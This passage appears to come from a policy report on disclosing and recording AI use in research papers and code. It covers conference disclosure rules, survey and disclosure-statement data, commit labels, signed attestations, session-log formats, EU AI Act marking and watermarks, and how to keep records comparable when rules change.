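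ICLR used to require authors to disclose any use of an LLM, but for papers due on 16 September 2026 it requires disclosure only for named tasks. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 12 of these, including generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, interpreting results and translating. Disclosure is only recommended for 16 others, including drafting, brainstorming, editing for readability, and creating or editing code. Every paper needs a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit.

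Two authors can still disagree about which entry on the list applies. The researcher's script, for example, falls under both "implement methods", where disclosure is required, and "create or edit software code", where it is recommended. But both authors can at least see that the list covers their use, which the word "substantive" doesn't guarantee.

Lists work less well for agents. Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, a second Vancouver presentation, point out that naming a single chatbot is not enough when one agent chooses others to do the work. They suggest asking which decisions the researcher handed over, and dividing the answer into what AI did, what people checked, and what nobody could check, such as steps the agent didn't log. For the bus paper, the most important fact is that the agent chose which records to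 drop. "Cleaned the dataset" leaves this out, and a researcher who read only the final table may not know that any records were dropped.

The best trigger for most institutions is probably a short list of named tasks followed by one open question taken from the substantive test: did AI make any other decision that a reader would need to know about? The list settles the common cases with little effort, and the question catches those the list omits.

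### What researchers expect and what authors disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi provide the most detailed basis in computer science for choosing which tasks a disclosure rule should list. Of the 35 leading conferences they found with disclosure policies, 21 linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's. Their 109 survey respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (AI use need not be disclosed) to 5 (it always should be). Each person rated every task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with the author leading and checking closely, and with the AI leading and the author checking loosely.

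The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes". Only synthetic data, theory-building and hypotheses rated 3.5 or higher. Ratings for a task rose by about 0.49 when the AI led and fell by 0.44 when the author did. That gap of nearly a full point is roughly the difference between the ratings for proposing a hypothesis and finding relevant literature. How someone used AI therefore matters about as much to readers as many of the differences between tasks, and a list of tasks alone omits it.

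The researchers also collected 12,577 disclosure statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 1,290 from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, and used a language model to sort them by task. The model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

| Task | Average rating (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
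| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Text polishing dominates the statements although it is among the five lowest-rated tasks. This doesn't prove that authors conceal the important uses, because far more papers have polished prose than synthetic data, and ICLR had told its authors to report everything. The mismatch is more a result of the any-use trigger, which produced thousands of statements about a task that few readers care about.

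The statements also often didn't contain what respondents wanted. Of the respondents, 71% wanted a declaration of responsibility, which most statements omit, and 62% wanted a description of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted the model's name. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed things the authors had not used AI for, the detail respondents wanted least.

One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. It described using a model for polishing, denied that the model had contributed to the ideas or experiments, and accepted full responsibility. Although it included every detail that readers expect, it can hardly have described all 95 projects accurately.

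Mohapatra and Pruthi propose making disclosure mandatory for tasks that rate 3.5 or more in the survey, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional below that. They also offer a template, and ICLR's 2027 example is almost identical. However, ICLR requires disclosure for more tasks, including translation, data cleaning and the design of experiments, which rated in the middle group. Disclosing translation can reveal to reviewers that an author isn't a native English speaker, so Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review.

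The cut-offs are not a strong guide for other fields, or even for computer science as a whole. Seventy of the 109 respondents had at most three years of research experience, and 56 had reviewed papers for less than a year. Their ratings varied so much that a panel of senior editors might well choose a different top three. Another field would do better to repeat the survey than to copy the list.

### Helping authors give the detail

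When authors have AI use to disclose, a form can prompt them for details that they would have to remember on their own if given a blank box. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) built such a form, described in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, after reading the policies of 11 publishers, examining 100 recent papers (two had AI statements) and holding design sessions with 11 academics. Eight of the academics had never written a disclosure.

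An author using DAISY sets a level of AI support, from none to high, for six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. The form also covers the tools and versions, the data given to them, safeguards and human review. The software turns the answers into a statement that the author can edit. Filling in the form takes an estimated 5 to 10 minutes.

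Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested DAISY with 31 authors, who each chose a paper they had worked on, wrote a disclosure statement unaided, and then used the form for the same paper. The researchers scored each statement on six elements that publishers ask for: the tool, its version, where it was used, why, how much, and who takes responsibility. The average score was 1.90 for unaided statements, 4.42 for those from the form, and 4.19 after the authors edited the form's output. Only 16% of the unaided statements specified where in the paper AI was used, against 81% of those from the form. The authors' comfort with their statements didn't fall. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine their own text, and seven the unedited DAISY version.

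Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement follows from the design, because the form has boxes for most of what they scored. Everyone also wrote the unaided statement first, and the lead author did the scoring. A more serious limit is that they had no record of what each author had done with AI, so a higher score means a fuller statement but not necessarily a more accurate one.

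One pair of statements shows how a form can improve disclosure but may also introduce errors. Without the DAISY form, an author reported using GPT-4o for grammar edits and said that the authors had written all the content. With it, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. This was a large and welcome correction, but the author also changed the model to ChatGPT 5.2, the version the form gave as an example. The author may have fixed a mistake or copied the example, so institutions building such forms should leave out example versions.

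The choice of boxes also limits what people report. DAISY had no box for literature searches, and only three authors added that use themselves. Any list of activities limits reports in the same way, including the bracketed words that one kernel developer proposed for commit labels. A form therefore needs an "other" box and regular revision.

### What detail costs

A more detailed statement is more useful to readers but takes more work to write, so fewer people are likely to provide one. Weaver and colleagues mention this trade-off when they discuss finer categories, but nobody seems to have measured how much disclosure falls as the number of questions grows. The DAISY test couldn't measure this because every participant had agreed to write a statement.

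Filling in a disclosure form takes little time. If each of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had required a form that took 5 to 10 minutes, the total would have been about 1,600 to 3,300 hours, a small fraction of the work behind the papers. Remembering months of AI use is harder, and each added detail gives a suspicious reviewer something else to object to. Some academics in the DAISY design sessions said they would keep a statement "high level" or mention AI only if it had played a substantial part. But the Federal Court of Canada asked for only a single sentence and received almost no declarations, so a light burden doesn't guarantee disclosure.

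ICLR deliberately makes disclosure burdensome for peer reviewers. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses a model must submit the original, self-written assessment and all exchanges with the model. The conference suggests that the reviewer consider skipping the model and sending the original. This is sensible if the aim is to discourage AI use, but if a journal only wants to know about AI use, the same demand would discourage honest disclosure.

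How much detail to request depends on what the institution will do with it. Suppose 250 papers at a journal needed a statement. A yes-or-no question might bring 150 honest answers, while a form asking for model versions, passages and checks might bring 60. An editor estimating how common AI use is should prefer the 150. If a particular model release later turns out to be faulty, the 60 are more useful, because the yes-or-no answers don't show which papers used that release.

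A journal can get part of both by asking everyone a few tick-box questions and requesting particulars only for tasks where an error could change the findings. Authors who used AI only to polish their English would finish in seconds, while the bus researcher would spend ten minutes explaining the agent. This puts the effort where readers need it, but it also gives authors a reason to leave the agent's box blank, since ticking it adds ten minutes of work.

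## Capturing the record automatically

A researcher can skip a form's questions about an AI agent to save time, but the agent's software can record the work as it happens. This record doesn't depend on the user's memory, and it depends on their honesty only to the extent that they can turn recording off or work elsewhere. Coding tools already make simple records of this kind, and some newer ones add digital signatures so that any changes can be detected.

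### Labels that coding tools write

When a coding agent saves a change, it often leaves its name in the commit. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for these names to find out how well AI-written code ages. They looked for accounts that belong to tools, tools' e-mail addresses, author names such as "Cursor Agent", and "Co-authored-by" trailers, which credit a second author. From 587,118 candidate projects they kept those with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. That left 6,699 projects with at least one labelled commit and traces of 29 tools. The analysis covers the five tools with more than 10,000 commits each, for a total of about 302,600 commits in 6,299 projects.

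The labels let Liu and colleagues follow a tool's code after it entered a project, which the kernel's developers had only speculated about. The team ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after the commit. The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, and 22.7% of the problems the team could track were still there in the latest version. But the team grouped all versions of each tool together, so the results can't show whether a particular release was at fault. They also didn't compare the tools' code with human code, because an unlabelled commit may contain AI code too.

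Two of the researchers tried to check 100 labelled commits by hand. They confirmed 99 but could not check the last because its project had disappeared. This is good evidence that the search rules worked, but it doesn't show how many AI-assisted commits had no label.

A study of a Cornell Tech course suggests that commit records can miss a lot of AI use. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, examined 23,065 commits by master's students who built interactive devices in the autumns of 2022, 2023 and 2025. None had a "Co-authored-by" trailer or similar label from an AI agent. Yet in 2025, 66% of the active projects named AI tools in their README files, the introductory documents where the course expected disclosure, and 42% credited a tool with a particular piece of work.

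Many of the 23,065 commits were unlikely to have a label, because the 2022 students worked before such tools were in wide use. The 2025 class is the better test, and its commits had no labels either. Some students probably pasted code from a chat window, which leaves no trace in Git, and an agent can also commit under the student's own name. The 2025 students made a median of 49 commits each, compared with 26 in 2022. Agents committing on their behalf could explain the increase, but so could students working faster.

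These labels are ordinary text in a commit message, so a programmer can delete one before saving the change, and anyone can type one that credits a tool they never used.

### An attestation, step by step

A cryptographic attestation, a machine-readable statement tied to a file's exact content and protected by a digital signature, makes such changes detectable. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that charges 2% on invoices paid more than 30 days late. The agent writes a new file, `late_fee.py`:

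```
1  def late_fee(days, amount):
2      if days <= 30:
3          return 0
4      return round(amount * 0.02, 2)
```

A recording tool can then attest to this file in five steps.

1. **Fingerprint the file.** The tool runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. Call this fingerprint A.
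2. **State what happened.** The tool writes a short statement that contains fingerprint A, the action, the tool and the input:

```
File:    late_fee.py, fingerprint A
Action:  created
Tool:    agent and version, model and version
Input:   the prompt, fingerprint P
```

3. **Sign the statement.** The tool combines the statement with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these words.
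4. **Timestamp it.** An independent service adds the current time to a fingerprint of the signed statement and signs the pair. This proves that the statement existed by then. Git's own dates prove much less, because they come from the programmer's computer, where the programmer can change the clock.
5. **Store it in a log that allows only additions.** The log keeps a running fingerprint, *L*ₙ = *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function, *e*ₙ is the newest entry and ‖ means "joined to". If the log's operator later alters entry 500, *L*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every value after it.

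The last step works only if somebody outside the log has saved a later value to compare. Public logs usually arrange their entries in a tree instead of a single chain, so someone can use about 20 fingerprints to prove that an entry is in a log of a million (2²⁰ is just over a million), without recomputing the rest.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the statement, but the statement may still be false. If the key is on the programmer's laptop, the programmer can sign a statement that leaves out the agent. If the company behind the agent keeps the key on its own servers, the programmer can't forge anything, but the company knows only what its model returned, and the programmer may have saved something else. The tool's signature also doesn't replace a sign-off, which the Linux kernel reserves for people.

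### When a person edits a line

A week later the programmer's manager decides that late fees should start after 14 days. The programmer changes 30 to 14 on line 2 and commits the file, which now has a different fingerprint, B.

The original attestation's signature, timestamp and log entry still pass their checks, but they cover a file with fingerprint A, and the current file has fingerprint B. A program that only compares fingerprints would report a mismatch for the whole file, though three of the four lines are unchanged. An investigator can retrieve the old version from Git, confirm that it matches A, and compare the two versions to find the edit. To keep the record complete, the programmer's editor would have to make a second attestation with A as the input and B as the output. Without one, the attestations don't show whether a person or another AI tool changed the number.

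Timing also affects the record's accuracy. If the programmer had changed 30 to 14 before the tool fingerprinted the file, the attestation would have listed the manager's decision as the agent's work. A tool can avoid this by fingerprinting the file as soon as the agent stops writing, and again when the programmer commits.

Recording authorship line by line works better when code is later edited. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the company behind the Cursor code editor, labels ranges of lines by contributor type: human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find out who wrote a line, a reader uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up that commit's record.

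| Record | After the agent's commit | After the edit to line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Co-authored-by" trailer | The commit had AI help | The first commit keeps its label; the second has none |
| Attestation of the file | The file matches | The current file doesn't match, but the old version does |
| Line ranges | Lines 1 to 4 came from the model | Lines 1, 3 and 4 came from the model; line 2 leads to the programmer's commit |

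The line record is the most informative of the three, but it credits the programmer with all of line 2, including the comparison the model wrote. Automatic formatting causes more trouble, because if a program re-indents the whole file, the lookup for every line stops at that commit unless the reader tells Git to skip it.

Merging can break the link altogether. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, message and history, so moving a commit onto newer code, or combining ten commits into one, produces a new identifier. A record filed under the old identifier then no longer points to the merged code. The signature proposal that Blake withdrew from the kernel list had a similar problem. Cursor lets each tool's developers decide how to handle such cases. The format allows a fingerprint for each range, which helps find moved code, but the example uses murmur3, a fast hash that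 doesn't resist deliberate forgery. Editing line 2 would change that fingerprint as well.

### C2PA, in-toto and SLSA

The main standard for images and other media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its records, called Content Credentials, are signed notes in a file's metadata. Camera makers use them to record where a picture came from. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches one to files such as PNGs and JPEGs. The note records that Claude made or processed the file and contains nothing about the user.

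According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, re-saving the file, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can remove the note. A researcher who pastes an AI-made diagram into a manuscript may therefore submit it without its credential, so it is worth keeping the original file.

In software, in-toto provides a general format for signed statements. Each statement has a subject, which lists the files and their fingerprints, and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about them. The late-fee statement above follows this pattern. Organisations can define their own predicates, so a company could use in-toto to record AI involvement today, but others would need to know the company's fields to read those records.

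SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels that uses in-toto statements to record how a finished program was built. The first build level requires a provenance record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third requires that service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. A company could use SLSA to prove that its billing program came from the commit with the 14-day rule and that nobody slipped in other code during the build, but the record would not show who or what wrote the rule.

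### Recording the agent's session

None of these standards preserves the conversation in which the code was developed, but several formats from 2026 try to. Cursor's draft was at version 0.1.0 in January, with backing from Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules and others, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026). The record can contain a link to the conversation, which usually stays on a company's server, so a reader depends on the company to keep it and grant access. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, loosely described the draft as "a standard way to check in prompts with every commit".

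The draft also requires very little. A valid record need only identify a file and a range of lines and mark them as AI, without a link, a model name or a signature. The draft still contains small errors too. Its schema requires a two-part version number such as "1.0", so its own examples, marked "0.1.0", would fail the check. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by a technology consultancy, found early interest from teams that want better traceability, but little more can be claimed for the format so far.

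A separate proposal, *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, defines a common format for the session itself, divided into messages, tool calls, reasoning and events. Companies can keep their extra fields, so converting a log to this format loses nothing. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, so it has no official standing yet.

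Programmers can record AI contributions automatically without waiting for a standard. The open-source tool *agentdiff* connects to Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and other agents and writes a signed record for every commit, listing the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt. *agent-trace CLI*, which follows Cursor's format, stores its records on the programmer's machine and shares them through Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it. Git doesn't copy notes by default when someone downloads a project, so colleagues have to request them.

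### The EU's duty to mark AI output

EU law now requires some AI output to carry a mark, whatever the user does. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to add a machine-readable mark to the output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment reproduced in *AI Act Documents* gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

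The European Commission (2026) interprets the duty narrowly in its guidelines of 20 July, which don't bind the courts. The guidelines exclude source code, including comments that form an integral part of it, so `late_fee.py` needs no mark. They also exclude grammar correction and other standard editing that doesn't change the meaning or style. Providers don't have to keep a history of who changed the content and when. The Commission says that information about the creator should not be processed for marking, because the purpose is to show how content arose and not who made it. An EU mark therefore can't replace a signature or byline.

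For text, Anthropic uses a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. Watermarking replaces that random pick with one determined by a secret key and the preceding few words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the text matches the pattern.

Marked text is harder to identify in short passages. As a simplified example, suppose each choice in unmarked text has a 50% chance of agreeing with the key. In a passage with 200 choices, at least 140 would agree by chance less than once in ten million passages. In a passage with 20 choices, the same 70% agreement or higher would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Research abstracts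 often exceed that, but most commit messages are shorter.

Code carries less of a watermark than prose because a different word would often break the program, which leaves few free choices. Proofread text also has little, because most of the words are the author's. A translation has a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the Commission lists translation among the exempt kinds of editing. If an author wrote a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, an editor could wrongly take the watermark as proof that Claude wrote the paper. Few editors can currently check for the watermark, because Anthropic offers detection only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers.

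Article 50(4) is closer to the disclosure rules of journals and courts, because it applies to those who use AI. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. They are exempt if a person has examined the substance and someone publicly identifiable takes editorial responsibility. According to William Fry, automated or superficial checks don't count, and a substantive AI edit after the human review cancels the exemption. A publisher relying on the exemption needs a dated record of the review and any later changes, and a provider's mark doesn't supply that record.

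### Pasted work and understanding

| Record | What it shows if valid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-written trailer | A tool, or someone using its name, labelled the commit | Whether unlabelled commits had AI help |
| Content Credential | The named tool made or processed this file | Whether the idea was the user's; anything at all once the metadata is gone |
| SLSA provenance | This program came from this source code | Who or what wrote the source |
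| Signed session log | Nobody has altered the log since signing | Work in any other tool |
| Text watermark | The model probably chose many of the words | Whether it wrote the text, translated it or heavily edited it |

A record made inside one tool doesn't cover work done outside it. If the programmer had asked a chatbot on a phone for the late-fee function and retyped it, the editor's log would show a person typing four lines. A log might show that 400 lines were pasted at once, but not whether they came from a chatbot, a colleague or the programmer's older project. An institution could require people to work only in a monitored environment, as some examinations do. That would be intrusive over months of research or legal work, and people could still get around it with a second device.

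Automatic records are much better at confirming that someone used AI than that they didn't. An empty AI log is little use to a programmer who wants credit for unassisted work, though a full log of their own typing and revisions would help.

Understanding is even harder to record. Parreira and colleagues note that "edited with AI" could describe a student who gave a model a whole assignment and submitted its first answer, or one who directed many rounds of changes. A session log would usually distinguish the two, and could also show that the late-fee programmer ran tests before committing. But a person can approve every step without reading it, or fully understand a first answer. Parreira's team suggests asking students what their device does with AI and whether they can explain why. For the late-fee function, the equivalent question would be why the code uses "less than or equal to", which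 means a payment on day 14 incurs no late fee. A programmer who can answer has probably read the line, even if AI wrote it.

### Confidentiality and the cost of keeping prompts

A session log contains far more than prompts. When an agent fixes a billing program, the log may include any customer records, configuration files and passwords the agent reads. Lawyers who keep prompts to comply with orders such as Judge Kang's also risk storing sensitive information.

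Where a tool stores the record therefore matters. agentdiff writes its records, including prompt excerpts, into the project's repository, so a public project would publish them. A log that allows only additions is worse for secrets, because nobody can remove an entry made by mistake. It is also a problem for personal data, which people may have a legal right to have erased.

The late-fee attestation avoids most of this by including only a fingerprint of the prompt. The company keeps the prompt and can produce it in a dispute, where anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Short prompts need extra protection because an outsider could fingerprint thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. The tool can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before fingerprinting it, then storing the string with the prompt. If the company later deletes both, the log entry reveals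 nothing about the prompt, but the company can no longer prove what it asked for.

Storing session logs costs little. A session of a million tokens is about 4 megabytes of text, so a programmer who runs 20 a day for 250 days produces about 20 gigabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping those logs costs roughly $5 a year. Putting them in the project's repository would be a mistake, though. If each of the 18,533 changes that Corbet counted for Linux 7.3 had a 4-megabyte log, the logs would add about 74 gigabytes, uncompressed, to every full copy of the history.

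The larger expense is staff time, because someone has to remove passwords, decide who may read the logs, and search them when a court or an auditor asks. A company can limit that work by keeping full logs on its own systems for a fixed period and putting only the tool, the model version, the line ranges and the log's fingerprint in the repository. That period should be at least as long as anyone could reasonably dispute the code, because the fingerprint can't verify a log that has been deleted.

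## Keeping old records usable after a rule changes

An organisation can keep all its records and still be unable to compare this year's with those from three years ago. For example, a journal's database might have only one column on AI, "Disclosure required?", with "no" entered for a 2025 paper. The author may have used no AI, or may have used it in a way that the 2025 rule exempted. If the journal later drops the exemption, nobody can tell from that entry whether the paper would need a statement under the new rule.

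### How a new trigger changes the count

Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 papers a year. Its authors use AI to polish the language of 300 papers and to draft text or analyse data in another 100, and half of each group disclose it. Under a rule that covers all AI use, the journal receives 200 disclosures, 150 about polishing and 50 about drafting or analysis. If the journal then exempts polishing and nothing else changes, it receives 50 disclosures the next year. Publishers have made similar exemptions. Wiley, for instance, requires disclosure of AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but not of basic help with spelling and grammar, according to *Generative AI in Publishing*.

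Authors used AI as much as before and were just as honest about it, but the totals fell by 75%. Someone who had only the totals might conclude that authors had given up AI or started to hide it.

| Rule during the year | Papers that need a statement | Disclosures | Disclosure rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all use | 400 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Exempts polishing from 1 July | 250 | 125 | 12.5% | 50% |
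| Exempts polishing all year | 100 | 50 | 5% | 50% |

In the middle row, the change takes effect halfway through a year, so the totals run 200, 125, 50 and an abrupt change of rule looks like a gradual trend. If a third of the authors who used to disclose polishing keep doing so out of habit, the final total is 100 instead of 50. Even a reader who knows about the new rule can't correct for this without knowing what each disclosure was about.

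Field-wide counts of AI disclosures also depend on which publishers ask for them. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, searched the full text of 12,866 engineering papers for statements that an AI tool had helped with the writing. These statements appeared in 1.1% of papers from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. But the 2025 rate was 7.0% at Elsevier, 1.4% at Wiley and zero at the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 papers with a statement, and Cokyasar thinks the total largely reflects where publishers ask for one. Words typical of language models became more common in all fourteen branches of engineering studied, so the chemistry publishers' authors probably weren't avoiding AI.

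Elsevier's share of these papers also grew, from 40.4% in 2022 to 46.9% in 2025. In 2025, the disclosure rate among other publishers was 1.3%, which was 5.7 percentage points lower than Elsevier's. The growth in Elsevier's share would therefore have raised the overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points (6.5% of papers × 5.7 points), even if no author had changed their behaviour.

The journal with 1,000 papers could have avoided the confusion by recording the task behind each disclosure. It could then report 50 disclosures of drafting or analysis in both years, and show the polishing series as ending when it stopped asking. More generally, whoever keeps the records should:

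1. store what happened separately from the decision about whether a rule required disclosure;
2. cite the rule version, meaning the exact text in force when someone made that decision;
3. add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place;
4. use different entries for "no AI used", "not asked" and "not known";
5. keep a table that translates old categories into new ones.

### Separating facts from judgements

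Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, proposes fields for documenting AI use in research. Cwik argues that even as tools, models and policies change, it will still make sense to record the task, the input, what the author did with the output, how someone checked it, how sensitive the material was and how it mattered to the paper. The table below adapts those fields to an invented paper on river pollution, whose author used ChatGPT twice.

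| Field | Use 1 | Use 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct spelling and grammar | Draft text from the author's notes |
| Part of the paper | Discussion | First three paragraphs of the Introduction |
| Tool and maker | ChatGPT, OpenAI | ChatGPT, OpenAI |
| Model version | Not known | GPT-4o |
| Date of use | 4 March 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
| Input | The author's own text | The author's notes, with no personal data |
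| What the author did with the output | Accepted the corrections, none of which restructured a sentence | Edited and kept two paragraphs, rewrote the third |
| Who checked it, and how | The author compared the old and new text | The author read every paper that the draft cited |
| Date of this entry | 14 April 2025 | 11 March 2025 |

None of these fields depends on a journal's rule. The model version for the grammar check is missing because the author wrote up the check almost six weeks late. Some tools never display a version. Elicit, an AI research tool, showed none when Cwik used it to search for policies, so Cwik recorded the subscription plan, the date and the exported report instead.

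Cwik's fields need two changes to keep records usable after a rule changes. They record where the author disclosed the use, but they should also record which rule the author was following. They should also include the model version for every use. For light polishing, Cwik asks only for the tool's name, an approximate date and a few general confirmations, and requires the model version and exact date only for more substantial uses. This saves effort, but if a later rule asks for the version behind every use, the shorter records will lack it.

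The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard way to separate the two kinds of information in its general model of provenance, *PROV-DM* (2013). The model describes history in terms of entities (things, such as a draft), activities (events, such as a drafting session) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility for what happened). An activity can also have a plan, the set of steps that an agent meant to follow. W3C's worked example covers two versions of a report and the policy under which the consortium published them. W3C suggests that auditors could use such a record to check that staff had followed the process.

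For the river paper, three lines in W3C's notation cover the main points:

```
wasGeneratedBy(intro-draft, drafting, 2025-03-11T10:20:00)
actedOnBehalfOf(chatgpt, author, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(disclosure-decision, author, rule-2025-01)
```

The first line records when the drafting session produced the draft. The second records that ChatGPT acted for the author, who under W3C's definition keeps some responsibility for the result. The third records the disclosure decision as a separate event, in which the author followed the January 2025 rule. When the rule changes, the author adds another decision without changing the first two lines.

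Facts and judgements can't be separated perfectly. "None of which restructured a sentence" is the author's assessment, and a strict editor might disagree. W3C recognises a similar difficulty with derivation. A painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas has used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Whether the rewritten third paragraph derives from ChatGPT's version is also debatable, and W3C leaves that decision to whoever writes the record. Keeping the text from before and after each use lets a later reader decide again.

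### One record under three rules

Suppose an author submits a paper in April 2025 and resubmits it twice, and the journal changes its rule each time. The three rules below are real but come from different institutions. The April rule, from one journal's *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, covers AI used to create, review, revise or edit any content. It requires authors to report the tool, its version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and the portions affected. The second is the current ICMJE principle, under which users name the tool and its purpose. The third is Wiley's rule for when disclosure is required.

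| Rule | Uses covered | Statement from the record |
|---|---|---|
| *Information Note* | Both | "ChatGPT (OpenAI, version not known) corrected spelling and grammar in the Discussion on 4 March 2025. ChatGPT (GPT-4o, OpenAI) drafted the first three paragraphs of the Introduction on 11 March 2025; the author rewrote the third." |
| ICMJE | Both | "The author used ChatGPT to correct spelling and grammar in the Discussion and to draft part of the Introduction." |
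| Wiley | The draft only | "The author used ChatGPT to draft part of the Introduction." |

The author can write each statement in a minute without trying to remember anything. The April statement has a gap, but an honest one.

If the same rules had come in the opposite order, an author who had saved only the published statements would have lacked details that the *Information Note* rule requires. The Wiley statement doesn't mention the grammar check, and neither it nor the ICMJE statement includes a date or version. The author would have had to reconstruct these details a year later, possibly from a chat history that no longer existed.

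### Citing the rule version

A useful citation of a journal's policy gives the institution, the title, the date the text took effect and the location of a copy that won't change. A link to the policy page alone is a poor citation because the text on the page may change.

Some institutions make it easy to find earlier versions of their rules. ICMJE's *Archives* holds past versions of its recommendations so that readers can trace the changes. The January 2026 update came with a list of the changed sections and a PDF in which ICMJE (2026) crossed out deleted text and added the new wording in callouts. The archived copy is marked as no longer current. W3C gives every version of a standard its own dated web address and keeps another address that always leads to the latest version. The Linux kernel's rules are in the same Git history as its code, so anyone can recover the wording from any date.

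Most journals and conferences do less. To trace the policies of four computing societies, Mohapatra and Pruthi had to use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages from time to time. Its copies can show that a policy changed between, say, 3 February and 20 May, but not on which day. A version that lasted only a week may not have been saved. The snapshots of journal policies that He and Bu took in January and October 2025 have the same gap. An author who submitted a paper in June can't rely on either source to prove what the rule was.

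The dated copy of the rule that a careful author saves should therefore stay with the record, along with a fingerprint of the file so others can confirm they have the same text.

The citation also explains why a record looks the way it does. An inventor's notes from mid-2025 might dwell on how much a person contributed compared with the AI model because they followed patent guidance that the USPTO rescinded that November. A reader in 2030 who didn't know this would find the emphasis puzzling.

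### Correcting without overwriting

In June 2025, the river paper's author finds an old screenshot showing that GPT-4.5, not GPT-4o, drafted the Introduction. Replacing the version number would make the record accurate, but the statement submitted in April names GPT-4o. An investigator who compared that statement with the corrected record might suspect that the author had lied.

Banks, insurers and others who must account for past decisions solve this with databases that store two kinds of time. Valid time is when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database contained it. *A Case Study of Temporal Data*, from the database company Teradata, uses both to track ownership of a Boston apartment through January 2010. Eva Nielsen bought it on 10 January, and the database recorded the purchase the same day. If a clerk had entered the sale on 15 January instead, the table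 would show that Nielsen owned the apartment from the 10th and that the database first recorded this on the 15th. SQL, the standard database language, has supported both since 2011.

The correction to the river paper then takes two rows:

| Model version | True on | In the record from | In the record until |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 March 2025 | 11 March 2025 | 2 June 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11 March 2025 | 2 June 2025 | Still current |

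The record lists GPT-4.5 as the model that drafted the Introduction, but it also keeps the entry from when the author submitted the paper, which named GPT-4o. Readers can therefore see that the April statement was an honest mistake. A spreadsheet can store this information as well as a specialised database can, provided nobody edits the old rows.

ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* similarly advises journals that correct a published article to publish a notice of the changes, post a new dated version, archive all earlier versions and mark them as out of date. It also advises citing the most recent version. That is sensible for an article but wrong for a rule, because a decision from April 2025 has to keep citing the text that applied then.

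ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical studies, gives every study a Record History tab that lists each version by the date the sponsor submitted it and names the sections that changed. A reader can compare any two versions, with deletions in red and additions in green. DataLookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026) gives the example of a Rett syndrome trial. The tab shows that version 6, from 24 July 2026, changed the status, oversight and contact sections, but a reader has to open the comparison to find out which fields changed. A record of AI use should therefore include a short reason with each correction, such as "screenshot found, wrong model named", so that an investigator doesn't have to compare versions to learn what happened.

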